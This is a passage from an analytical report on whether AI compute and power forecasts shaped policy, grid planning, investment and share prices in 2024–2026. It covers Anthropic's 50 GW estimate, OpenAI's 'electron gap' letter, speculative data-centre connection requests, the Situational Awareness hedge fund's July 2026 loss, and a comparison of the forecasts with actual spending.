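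The opening of Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), describes AI's needs for electricity and compute as vast and "set to surge" but gives no figure in gigawatts. Biden told the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could have leading-edge data centres running by the end of 2027. The companies had to pay for the construction and match it with new clean power. RAND's report came out two weeks later, so the published version cannot have influenced the order.

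President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack. Although he and his predecessor disagreed about most energy policy, his replacement order also offered AI companies federal land and faster permits, but it favoured gas, coal and nuclear power.

### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Two days before the revocation, Anthropic published its own proposals, arguing that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It reached this figure in two ways.

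One started from other organisations' estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast 56 GW of AI computing equipment in the United States by 2028, and RAND's extrapolation implied 117 GW worldwide. The United States uses almost half of the world's data-centre power, so its share of RAND's total would be a little over 50 GW. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected 74–132 GW for US data centres of all kinds.

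The other calculation was based on the number of companies. If four or five US developers each needed a 5 GW site, training would take 20–25 GW in total. Anthropic expected running the finished models for customers to take at least as much again.

The two methods agree but are not independent, because both assume the race to build larger models continues at full speed. Anthropic also wrote that the United States *must* keep pace with global growth to stay at the frontier, so the 50 GW figure is partly a statement of what the country ought to have. EPRI's main projection, published the following month, starts from 5 GW in the United States in 2025 and reaches only about 22 GW by 2028. EPRI did not expect 50 GW until around 2030.

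Anthropic noted that experts disagreed and cited a 2023 forecast of only 14–19 GW worldwide in 2028. RAND's figure for the same year was at least six times as high. Estimates that change this much in two years are a weak basis for planning a power station that will run for forty years.

Anthropic's proposals do not depend much on the exact number. It asked for data centres on federal land, which would avoid state and local zoning, and for faster environmental reviews. It also wanted loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment and federal power to force utilities to connect data centres where national security required it. It argued that the need was urgent because construction could take two years, so a site opening in 2028 needed its permits by 2026, and many of the approvals took at least as long.

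### Rivalry with China

Some of the most ambitious requests for public support relied less on forecasts of computing power than on a comparison with China. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top recommendation. MeriTalk reports that the commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. The proposal included multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

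Aschenbrenner's essay had predicted and defended a government AGI project five months earlier, and Ivanka Trump had recommended the essay online. The resemblance makes it plausible that the essay influenced the commission. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common, and the commission's job is to look for ways China might overtake the United States, so it could have reached the same idea on its own.

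In OpenAI's October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. He called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 GW a year, which he said would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and supply AI. OpenAI's own Stargate plan totaled 10 GW, a tenth of one year's target.

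More than four-fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time. Much of the new American capacity was solar too, so the ratio between the countries is less misleading than the totals. The comparison is a poor measure of how much power AI needs in either country, because China was also electrifying its factories and cars.

OpenAI also asked for money in the letter. US law gives companies that build chip factories a tax credit, which SiliconANGLE (2025) puts at 35% of the investment. OpenAI wanted Congress to extend it to AI servers and data centres. If the whole $500 billion planned for Stargate had qualified, the credit would have been worth $175 billion. Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid parts and materials.

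A subsidy of this kind makes a spending forecast more likely to come true, whether or not readers believe the forecast. In the linear model, the subsidy would raise *a*, the part of spending that does not depend on the forecast. But if officials grant the subsidy because of the forecast, the extra spending is part of the feedback and raises *b* instead.

### The Energy Department's reliability report

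In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a study of whether the grid could meet demand in 2030. The department assumed 50 GW of new demand from data centres, a figure within a wide range of outside estimates. It calculated that if about 104 GW of old plants closed on schedule, expected power cuts could rise from about eight hours a year to more than 800. Critics objected that the study counted only new power stations that were already well advanced.

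The department had also begun ordering old plants to stay open, using a law meant for emergencies. On 23 May 2025, it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before the plant was due to close. A week later, it gave a similar order for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. Both orders lasted 90 days, and the department then renewed them. The published study can't have caused the first orders, which came more than a month before it. It could have influenced the renewals, or given officials a better argument for keeping plants open when they already wanted to do so.

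### What a citation proves

A forecast's appearance in a policy text, like its appearance in a company document, proves only that someone used it (generic performativity), because officials may have chosen the measure first. Some forecasters also receive funding from organizations with an interest in the subject. Jonathan Koomey, who had rebutted the 1999 claim about computers and electricity, worked on the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). Nvidia paid for that guide, and Koomey disclosed other funding from AMD, Amazon and Microsoft. Readers who see the guide cited in a policy document may not know who paid for it, though the funding does not show that the guide was wrong.

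A better test of a forecast's influence is whether a different number would have changed the measure. Biden would probably have offered the same federal sites if his adviser had expected 2 GW data centres. Anthropic's list of reforms would make as much sense if the forecast were 30 GW instead of 50. But the Energy Department's result depended directly on how many data centres it assumed, because fewer would have meant fewer hours of power cuts.

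In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that governments presented AI as inevitable and certain to transform society, and in the same documents announced funding, research centres and new rules. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring about a future by describing it and committing resources to it. Biden's order fits this description, because it promised that frontier AI "can, and will, continue to be built here" and he had the power to help bring that about.

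Their evidence is the documents themselves, which show that the language and the money appeared together but can't show how much money governments would have committed if they had described AI more modestly. The argument is most persuasive about the direction of policy. Once a government treats rapid growth in AI as a fact, its officials discuss how to supply the power and seldom discuss whether they should supply it.

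### How a forecast passes through the grid

The connection between forecast and outcome is easier to trace on the grid, because utilities routinely have to act on demand forecasts. A developer who wants to build a data centre asks the local utility for a connection and says how much power the site will need. The utility adds some or all of that power to its demand forecast and takes the forecast to state regulators, who decide whether it may build new power plants and lines and recover the cost from customers. When the new supply is ready, the utility can connect more data centres, and their developers can cite that supply when they seek tenants and loans.

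In part of the country, the demand forecast affects prices years before the expected data centres are built. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, pays power stations in advance to be available, and buys enough capacity to meet its own demand forecast. After the auction of July 2024, PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres. A higher forecast leads directly to larger payments to power stations, which encourages their owners to keep old plants open and build new ones. This is effective performativity, and it works through the auction without an essay having to persuade anyone.

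Unlike in 1999, new electricity supply can also raise demand. AI developers say they are short of electricity, so new supply can let them build data centres that would otherwise have been delayed or built elsewhere. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that electricity use by US data centres has already grown from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to more than 200 in 2025, when it made up 4.8% of national demand.

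But more power supply can increase demand only while developers still have the chips and the customers. The consultancy London Economics (2025) argued that US forecasts already exceeded what the world's chip factories could support. According to CIO Dive, grid operators expected 57 GW of new data-centre demand in six years, while London Economics calculated that new chips through 2030 could support 63 GW worldwide. The United States would need more than 90% of those chips, although it accounts for a little under half of chip demand.

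The objection depends on a very cautious estimate of chip supply. Supplying 63 GW over six years means about 10.5 GW a year, roughly what EPRI thought AI investment in 2025 alone could buy, so London Economics was in effect assuming that deliveries would hardly grow. In EPRI's main projection, world AI capacity rises by 110 GW by 2030, and 57 GW would be about half of that increase. The US forecasts may still be too high, but chip supply would rule them out only if it nearly stopped growing.

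### Requests for data centres that may never exist

Because a connection request costs far less than a data centre, a developer who is unsure where power will be available can apply to several utilities, and each may count the whole project. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site but files four requests can add as much as 2,000 megawatts to the combined forecasts. Other applicants have no tenant or chips, and hope to sell a site with a connection to someone who does.

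A forecast of power shortages gives every developer more reason to apply early and in several places, and the longer queue then looks like evidence for the forecast. Palacio-Vera's trackers would behave this way. The forecast of *requests* quickly fulfils itself, but the number of data centres under construction may not change.

Figures for future demand can differ widely, as they do in Texas. By late 2025, the operator of the main Texas grid, ERCOT, had more than 200 GW of requests from large users, over twice its record peak demand of 91 GW. *AI for AI* quotes an estimate of roughly 100 GW of planned data-centre capacity in the state. ERCOT's own 2025 forecast included only 33 GW of new demand from data centres and cryptocurrency mining by 2031, though that would still add 36% to the record peak. The three figures count different things, but a newspaper or an investor could quote any of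 them as the growth of AI in Texas. In 2025 the state passed a law that requires large applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

A rule change in Ohio came close to testing how much of the demand for power was speculative. American Electric Power's Ohio utility had about 30 GW of data-centre requests. In July 2025 state regulators approved a rule requiring new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. When the utility counted again a few months later, about 13 GW remained. More than half of the requested demand had disappeared, although nothing about AI had changed. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects and moved to a state with easier terms, so the 17 GW drop is an upper limit on how much of the queue was speculative.

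The Ohio rule also determines who pays if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a utility builds plant and lines for a data centre that cost customers $200 million a year, and the data centre takes only half of the power. If bills follow consumption, other customers cover $100 million a year for equipment they do not need. With an 85% minimum, they cover $30 million. Resources reports research from Harvard on how confidential agreements between utilities and data centres can shift costs to other customers in this way.

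A minimum payment also changes the developer's incentives. Without one, a developer gains if the forecast is right and loses little if it is wrong, so it has reason to ask for too much power. Biden's order required AI companies to finance their own infrastructure, which would have had a similar effect. In OpenAI's letter, Lehane also suggested connecting data centres before all grid upgrades are complete if they agree to cut their use when supply is tight. This would reduce the amount at risk, because less plant would be built for demand that might not arrive.

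### When the forecast provokes resistance

People can believe a forecast of huge demand and still not want to supply it. Households that expect data centres to raise their bills can object to new ones, and towns can refuse permission. London Economics found that local opposition had delayed or stopped some projects, and that some states were reconsidering their tax incentives. According to Resources, some places were considering or had passed moratoria on construction. These opponents usually accept the forecast of demand, and object because they expect the data centres to be built.

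Texas, which has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state, paused approvals in August 2026. If such a pause stops projects that had chips and tenants, the forecast has helped to prevent the growth it predicted. If the pause mostly removes duplicates and speculators, construction barely slows, and may even speed up because serious applicants wait less. The number of gigawatts in the queue would fall by the same amount in both cases.

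Federal rules can also either help developers or restrain them. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, to standardise how large users connect to the grid. OpenAI welcomed the request because it expected faster connections. The commission issued orders on large loads in June 2026. Common rules can shorten the wait for a developer with a real project, but they can also make it harder to file requests cheaply or leave the costs to others. Counting every new rule as resistance would therefore overstate how much resistance the forecasts provoked.

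OpenAI met clearer resistance in November 2025, after its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a public event that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to make its borrowing cheaper. Under such a backstop, the government would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI could not pay. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar withdrew the word "backstop", and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg reported the next day on the October letter and its request for a tax credit.

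By then OpenAI had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion. The size of that sum had helped persuade suppliers that the company was serious, but after Friar mentioned a guarantee, it raised the question of who would lose the money if the revenue did not come. The claim about spending had thus damaged confidence in the claim about revenue. The request for a tax credit, which would also have put public money into data centres, had drawn little attention in the ten days before Friar's remark.

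Dario Amodei's two essays titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" use the expectation of rapid progress as a reason to slow down. His company had used the same expectation in July 2025 to ask for 50 GW of power and quicker permits. A reader who accepts his conversion claim could therefore reasonably support either building more power stations or pausing AI development.

This makes b harder to measure, because b combines responses in opposite directions. If a forecast that is $100 billion higher leads investors to spend another $50 billion, and refusals and delays remove $20 billion of that, b is 0.3. Counting only the investors' response would give 0.5. The balance can also shift during a boom. Early forecasts reach mostly investors and engineers, while later ones also reach people who have seen a data centre go up nearby and their electricity bill rise.

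## Market events: how prices and capital responded to the forecasts

Investors can act on a forecast within minutes, while a utility may need years to build a power line, so share prices are a good place to look for any immediate effect. They are a poorer guide to construction, because a company receives no money when investors trade its existing shares. It pays for chips and buildings with earnings, loans and the sale of new shares.

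### A hedge fund named after the essay

Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience when he founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* A hedge fund invests for institutions and wealthy people, and may borrow money or bet that prices will fall. The fund first sold stakes to investors on 1 November 2024, five months after the essay, according to regulatory filings collected in *situational awareness lp* (2026).

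The early backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the starting capital at roughly $225 million, while *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (Hindustan Times) puts it at $100 million. Aschenbrenner had no investment record, so the backers had to rely on the essay and on what they knew of him personally. This is one of the clearest cases of a published forecast attracting money, although backers who already agreed with the essay may have needed little persuading.

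The fund invested in companies that sell what AI developers need. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the fund had reached $1.5 billion. Its holdings then included the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom and the electricity producers Vistra and Constellation. By early 2026 its largest US holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026). It also owned stakes in CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI computing), and in several bitcoin miners that were converting their sites for AI. *SK Hynix Called The Nvidia Of The Reinforcement Learning Era* (IBTimes Australia) reported that the fund's largest position for much of its history was SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker.

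The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026, both after fees, according to the German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. Together, these returns would multiply an investment by almost 16 (2.93 × 5.39), turning $225 million into about $3.6 billion. Estimates of the fund's peak assets range from more than $20 billion in Stanciuc's article to $45 billion in Business Standard, so later investors and borrowed money must account for most of its size. The common claim that Aschenbrenner turned $100 million into $40 billion wrongly counts money that other people brought in as gains from his stock picking.

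### Why the filings overstate its size

Large US investors must publish a quarterly list of their US-listed holdings, called Form 13F, and newspapers often use the total as a measure of a fund's size. That total is misleading for a fund that trades options, which are rights to buy shares (calls) or sell them (puts). An option usually costs a fraction of the share price, but the form lists the full value of the shares it covers.

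The fund's filing for March 2026 totaled $13.68 billion, which *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) describes as more than double the previous size. Of that total, $8.46 billion was put options on chip companies, which gain value when the companies' shares fall. The rest came to about $5.2 billion. More than 60% of the total was therefore insurance against a fall in chip shares, or a bet on one, rather than a bet on the AI boom.

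In the September filing, the shares covered by the fund's call options add up to $1.04 billion, according to Business Standard's list, but Mint reports that the fund spent about $315 million on call options that month. If these are the same options, the form shows them at more than three times their cost. The form also leaves out short positions and shares that trade only abroad, so SK Hynix did not appear while its shares traded only in Seoul.

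| Date | Reported size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $100 million to $225 million | Money from the first investors |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | Assets under management |
| End of 2025 | $5.5 billion | US-listed positions |
| End of March 2026 | $13.7 billion | US-listed positions, including $8.5 billion of put options |
| Peak, mid-2026 | over $20 billion to $45 billion | All assets; the highest figure includes borrowing and private stakes |
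| After the July sale | about $10 billion | Mostly private stakes |
| End of September 2026 | $1.6 billion | US-listed positions, including $1.0 billion of call options |

### The loss of July 2026

In July the fund lost 67% of its value. According to Mint, it entered the month with $160 of shares and short positions worth $100 in others for every $100 of its investors' capital. In a short position, an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. If the shares the fund owned fell by 30% and those it had sold short rose by 19%, it would lose $48 and $19, or $67 in all.

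The fund lost money both on companies it had bet would rise and on companies it had bet would fall. SK Hynix and Kioxia, another memory-chip maker, fell by 55% to 65%. Micron, which the fund had shorted, fell by only about 30%, so that gain covered little of the loss. Some of the software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against rose by as much as 50%.

Stanciuc reports leverage of roughly four to one, well above the figures in the letter. The difference may be one of timing, because leverage rises as capital shrinks. In the example, a 20% fall in the value of the purchases would reduce capital by $32, to $68. The remaining $128 of purchases and the $100 of short positions would then total about 3.4 times capital, up from 2.6 times at the start.

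The fund's brokers demanded more collateral, and on 30 July it sold about $16 billion of shares in one block, reportedly to Ken Griffin's hedge fund, Citadel. News outlets reported that the fund had liquidated almost its whole public portfolio. According to IBTimes Australia, Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that the block trade let the fund sell roughly half of its publicly traded holdings, close all its short positions and stop borrowing from its brokers.

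The shares the fund sold rose by 20% or more on the same day, which suggests other traders had pushed prices down because they expected the sale. Portfolio insurance may have worsened the 1987 crash in a similar way. Aschenbrenner suspected that somebody had leaked the fund's positions. But the fund had already lost about 31% by 22 July, before the final week of rumours, so forced selling does not explain the whole fall.

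Investors received a 167-page letter about these events on 24 November. Aschenbrenner took responsibility and wrote that the fund "should never have been at risk". Stanciuc also blames risk management rather than the idea behind the investments. But Aschenbrenner wrote that July should have been "a 50%+ drawdown", so by his estimate a better-built fund with the same ideas would still have lost at least half its value, and poor construction explains at most about a quarter of the loss. A bad month for shares is weak evidence about AI in 2028, though it mattered a great deal to investors who had borrowed.

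Most of the letter was a new forecast. Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments impose heavy restrictions. Anthropic is one of the fund's largest holdings, and Hindustan Times notes that he is married to Dario Amodei's chief of staff. He is well informed about the company and has a strong interest in others accepting his forecast.

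### SharonAI and SK Hynix

Shares in SharonAI, a little-known Australian neocloud, rose by more than 50% after the letter circulated widely in late November. A rise that large and fast is hard to explain without the letter, though a proper test would compare SharonAI with similar companies over the same days. The letter had less effect on Anthropic, a much larger company that it recommended warmly. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports that Anthropic's shares fell to a low of $73.85 the day after investors received the letter, then closed at $91.88 two days later.

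The fund already held SharonAI. Its 8.07 million shares were worth $440.67 million at the end of September, or about $54.60 each. The price then fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November, to around $20. A 50% rise from there brings it to about $31, still more than 40% below the September price. The September filing does not show whether the fund kept its shares through the fall, but if it did, the price rise from its own letter offset part of its loss.

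A higher share price could help SharonAI build data centres if the company sold new shares. To raise $300 million, it would have to issue 15 million shares at $20 but only 10 million at $30. There is no evidence that it sold new shares at the higher price. The episode therefore shows that a forecast changed a price, which is an effect on the economy in MacKenzie's sense, but it doesn't show that the forecast added computing capacity.

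The other sign of influence is closer to actual production. According to Hindustan Times, the fund claims in the letter that it arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix. Inc. Russia reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron became strategic partners in Anthropic's funding round in May 2026. In July, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that Anthropic had asked SK Hynix to help supply chips that Anthropic planned to design itself (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says*).

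The claim about the meeting comes from a fund whose investors value its contacts, and nobody else seems to have confirmed it. Even if it is true, the two companies would probably have met anyway, because Anthropic needed memory and only a few companies make the advanced kind. Nvidia, OpenAI and Broadcom were also asking SK Hynix for more memory than it had expected. The introduction may have saved some months. It depended more on Aschenbrenner's personal connections than on anybody reading his forecast, although the essay had helped him make those connections.

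Buying new shares would contribute more directly, because the money goes to the company that issues them. The $16 billion block in July only changed hands between two hedge funds. SK Hynix, which builds chip factories, raised $26.5 billion by listing on Nasdaq on 10 July. IBTimes Australia reports that the fund and two other investment firms had indicated interest in up to $7 billion of the offering, but this did not commit them to buy, and the fund was about to run short of cash.

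### Falls in share prices and plans to spend

Belief in the forecasts did not stop AI shares from falling, sometimes very fast. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia fell by 17% and lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. Aschenbrenner's essay, published seven months earlier, had described cheaper training as a source of faster progress, so anyone who believed it had a reason to buy Nvidia that morning, but there were too few such buyers to hold up the price.

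Spending kept rising. The four largest buyers of data centres are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. They spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. At an annual rate, that is about 80% more than in 2024.

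The share price falls of 2026 allow a closer comparison, because Fitzgerald recorded the four companies' spending plans before and after them. In July, shares in the memory-chip maker Sandisk fell to less than half of their June high, and the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than 10%.

October was worse for companies that supply computing. The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October and was 7.8% below it by 30 October. Intel's shares fell 28.6% that day after a disappointing forecast, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*.

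| Company | Spending plan in January 2026 | Plan in July | Change by late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | none |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | none |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | minimum raised by $5 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | cut by $5 billion, to $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | maximum down by $5 billion, to $740 billion |

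Only Microsoft made a cut, of $5 billion, and share prices did not cause it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期* that some of the computing capacity Microsoft had ordered from outside providers arrived late. It also describes the $170 billion as planned spending for the financial year ending June 2027, so the totals mix different periods.

Investors were, if anything, asking for less spending. Meta's shares fell nearly 7% on 22 October after it raised the low end of its planned spending range by $5 billion and reported disappointing profits, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*. Meta kept the increase. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, so other shareholders could sell their shares but not overrule him.

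Plans may also have held steady because the companies could no longer change them. Meta disclosed about $825 billion of future leases and contracts, and more than $450 billion of that cannot be canceled. Companies' plans for years in which they have committed less are a better test. Alphabet said in late October that it still expected spending to rise significantly in 2027, and the Taiwanese report puts the figure above $300 billion.

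That independence may not last. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after paying for their investments. In the same quarter of 2026, they were short by $45.2 billion. Companies that spend more than they take in have to use their savings or turn to investors, and the price at which investors will lend or buy shares then starts to matter.

Neoclouds already face high borrowing costs. In October the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default passed 11% a year, and yields on some of its bonds topped 15%, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure, credit risks mount*, which reproduces a CNBC report. At 15%, each new $1 billion of debt costs $150 million a year in interest. SK Hynix also withdrew a planned share sale by Solidigm, its US storage business, because of market conditions. SK Hynix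 had expected the sale to make its investments easier to fund. Falling prices had thus closed off a source of money within a few weeks, although there are no reports yet that SK Hynix has cancelled a factory or data centre as a result.

People who expected AI to progress very quickly helped push prices down. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* lists remarks by Amodei and Altman in September among the reasons for the fall, because investors worried that AI development would slow. It also mentions debt and the chance that a Democratic Congress would restrict data centres. Aschenbrenner shares Amodei's belief in the conversion claim but was buying in September.

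### Measuring the effect of stories on investment

Single events leave too many possible causes, so economists have looked for patterns across thousands of companies. Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, measured how optimistic US public companies sounded in their annual reports. They counted positive and negative words from a dictionary made for financial documents, in about 100,000 reports from 1995 to 2018. A company counted as optimistic in a given year if its score was at or above the median for the whole sample. They then estimated an equation of this form:

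growth in employment = δ × optimism + company effect + industry-and-year effect + other controls

Optimism is 1 for an optimistic company and 0 for any other. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, such as one always growing faster than another, and the industry-and-year effect removes booms that affect a whole industry. The remaining variation shows whether a company hires more in years when it sounds more optimistic than usual for its industry.

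The estimate of δ is 3.6 percentage points. For a company with 10,000 employees, this would raise growth from 2% to about 5.6%, leaving it with 10,560 employees instead of 10,200. Adding controls for productivity and finances lowers the estimate to between 2.5 and 3.1 points. Flynn and Sastry found an effect of similar size on investment. Their later summary, *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), gives 2.6 points for hiring.

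Flynn and Sastry found good evidence that managers' optimism was not simply accurate inside information, which could have caused both the optimistic language and the hiring. Optimistic companies went on to have lower share returns and falling profitability, and their managers' sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high. They also found similar effects on hiring when a chief executive's death, illness or retirement changed the company's tone.

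Optimism also spread. When the share of optimistic companies rose by 10 percentage points, any one company was about 3 points more likely to be optimistic the following year. Using a model of the whole economy, Flynn and Sastry attribute 32% of the fall in output in the early-2000s recession, and 18% in the 2007–2009 recession, to changes in optimism. The same data did not support the idea that general optimism can settle permanently at either a high or a low level. They could not rule this out for many narrower stories, which may therefore take over or die out depending on how many people believe them at the start. This resembles the earlier example in which a forecast of $200 billion and one of $800 billion could each come true.

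These results do not give a value of b for AI. They are based on a company's own tone, so the hiring and investment estimates are closer to r, the spending that follows from expectations, than to w, the weight people give to somebody else's forecast. The estimates of how optimism spreads are closer to w, but they cover other companies' reports, not essays or charts. The sample ends in 2018 and leaves out utilities, which now have to decide whether to build power stations for data centres. Optimism also adds only three or four points to investment growth, which cannot explain much of an 84% rise in the four companies' quarterly spending in one year unless the AI story has had a far stronger effect than the average story.

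*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared how much Chinese companies talked about AI with how much they later invested in it. Companies that talked more invested more over the following four quarters. But when the study compared each company only with itself at other times, more talk did not predict more investment. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk predicted less investment. The likely explanation is that some kinds of company both talk about AI and invest in it, while others talk about it to impress investors.

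The Chinese result need not contradict Flynn and Sastry. General optimism in an annual report may reflect what managers believe, while a mention of AI may be advertising, so a company that repeats a forecast may not have been persuaded by it. However, the Chinese study does not test whether hearing an outside forecast changes investment, and failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

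### The argument that AI is a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, compares 58 technologies to learn why some produced bubbles and others did not. Radio produced a bubble but lasers did not, though both became important. Goldfarb and Kirsch look for four conditions: deep uncertainty about how the technology will make money, "pure-play" companies whose value depends almost entirely on it, inexperienced investors, and a persuasive story about its future. Goldfarb told Wired magazine in 2025 that AI scored eight on their scale of zero to eight.

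The events of 2026 fit most of the conditions. Nobody knows who will keep the profits from AI. Neoclouds are pure plays, and so is Anthropic, whose shares the public could buy from November. A first-time investor with a persuasive essay ran the fund, although his backers were experienced and rich. Debt adds to the worry. Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build data centres, lost almost half its value between September and December 2025, according to Semafor's *US tech stocks slide as bubble concerns mount* (2025). Semafor also quoted an executive at the hedge fund Bridgewater who saw a reasonable probability of a bubble soon.

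Suppliers also help finance some of their own customers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron invested in Anthropic, which buys memory. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. A sale the seller helped finance is weaker evidence of demand than one the customer funds itself.

People who reject the word "bubble" point out that customers want more computing than companies can supply. In the third quarter of 2026, sales at Amazon's cloud business were $46 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%. Microsoft underspent its budget because capacity arrived late. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said in October that demand for the neoclouds was "off the charts" and that they needed more capital than investors were offering.

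A shortage of computing power is evidence against the claim that companies are building data centres that nobody will use, as telecoms companies did with some of their cable in 2000. It does not settle whether the shares are worth their price. Customers may be buying computing with investors' money, or using it for products that never earn a profit. Even if all of them pay, a company that can borrow only at 15% may fail before its contracts pay off. Chips also age quickly, and about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier. The company can therefore adjust sooner if demand falls, but has less time to earn the money back.

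The consultancy Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will close or merge into other companies by 2030. That would wipe out many shareholders' investments, but it wouldn't necessarily remove any computing power. A buyer could take over a bankrupt company's data centre and run the same chips with less debt to repay. The risk is to capacity that hasn't been built yet, because lenders can refuse to finance a neocloud's next site.

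## Comparing the forecasts with what happened

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI during 2026. By the end of September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had together spent more than $515 billion on capital expenditure, according to Fitzgerald, and they planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. The fifth is probably SpaceX, whose planned 2026 investment of $88.1 billion, reported by Finance.ua, would account for the difference.

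### Spending and power

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, SpaceX's rockets, and the ordinary websites and databases that the cloud companies run. Finance.ua reports only that most of the four companies' third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites. If about two thirds of the $740 billion was for AI, the four companies alone would match Aschenbrenner's figure for the world. Oracle, the neoclouds and Chinese companies were also building, so his forecast was probably somewhat low.

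He also came close on the growth rate. He expected world AI investment to grow 3.3-fold in two years. The four companies' total spending has grown about 2.9-fold in that time, from about $250 billion in 2024. The AI part probably grew faster than the total. If $100 billion a year of their spending was unrelated to AI, their AI spending rose from about $150 billion to about $630 billion, or 4.2-fold.

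In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner had forecast about one gigawatt. His forecast for the power used by all AI systems was less accurate. He had forecast 5% of US electricity output. EPRI's estimate of 10 GW worldwide in 2025, with one more year of growth at 64%, gives about 16 GW, which is between 3% and 4% of average US output.

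| Claim about 2026 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment (Aschenbrenner) | about $500 billion | $720–740 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
| Spending on AI data centres (AI 2027) | $600 billion | the same $720–740 billion |
| Power of the largest cluster (Aschenbrenner) | about 1 GW | about 946 MW in September |
| Power for all AI, relative to US output (Aschenbrenner) | 5% | 3–4%, extrapolated from a 2025 estimate |

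Extrapolation worked much worse for the 2018 post *AI and Compute*. If computing power had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, as in the post's trend, the 2026 equivalent of a $5 million cluster in 2018 would cost about $140 trillion, even with computing per dollar improving by 35% a year. That is more than the world produces in a year. The post covered six years in which developers moved from very cheap experiments to runs costing millions of dollars, and growth that fast could continue only while the sums were small.

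Aschenbrenner's 2026 figures alone would therefore make the method look better than it is. He projected slower growth, about threefold a year, and also checked what continuing the trend would cost.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the growth of training compute at four to five times a year since 2010. A developer can use more compute by buying a more expensive cluster, by getting more computing for each dollar, or by running the cluster for longer:

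training compute = cluster cost × computing speed per dollar × length of run

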